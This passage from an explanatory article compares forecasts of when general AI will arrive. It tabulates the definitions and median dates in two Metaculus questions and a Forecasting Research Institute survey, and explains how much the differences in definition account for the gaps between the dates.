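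Some effects may come from abilities that nobody listed. Mowshowitz reports that the US government and eight technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, have urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break, following recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. He concludes that AI will gain capabilities people hadn't considered, and that it's wrong to assume it will do only the things on a given list.

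Effects on the economy as a whole would arguably come later. In Davidson's model, automating half of all tasks much more than doubles output only if AI does far more of each automated task than people did.

### The bar in forecasting questions

Forecasting questions have to define general AI, so they show how much the date depends on the definition. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two such questions, and its July 2026 question list gives dates for both. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

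| Question | What the AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a common-sense language test and SAT mathematics, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on exam questions and programming problems | October 2032 |
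| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

About 1,800 people had answered one Metaculus question and 1,900 the other. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, so most of the four-year gap between their dates likely comes from the different definitions. The further gap of 15 years or more to the institute's dates is harder to interpret, because both the forecasters and the definition differ. But the institute's experts and superforecasters, who were given the same definition, were only three years apart.

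Neither Metaculus question sets a firm limit on when general AI will arrive. The harder question's model car test requires a robot body, or at least control of one, so an AI that matched people at every mental ability could still fail it. A system could also pass all of the harder question's tests without remembering anything from the week before, and it would still be missing a tenth of the total AGI Score.
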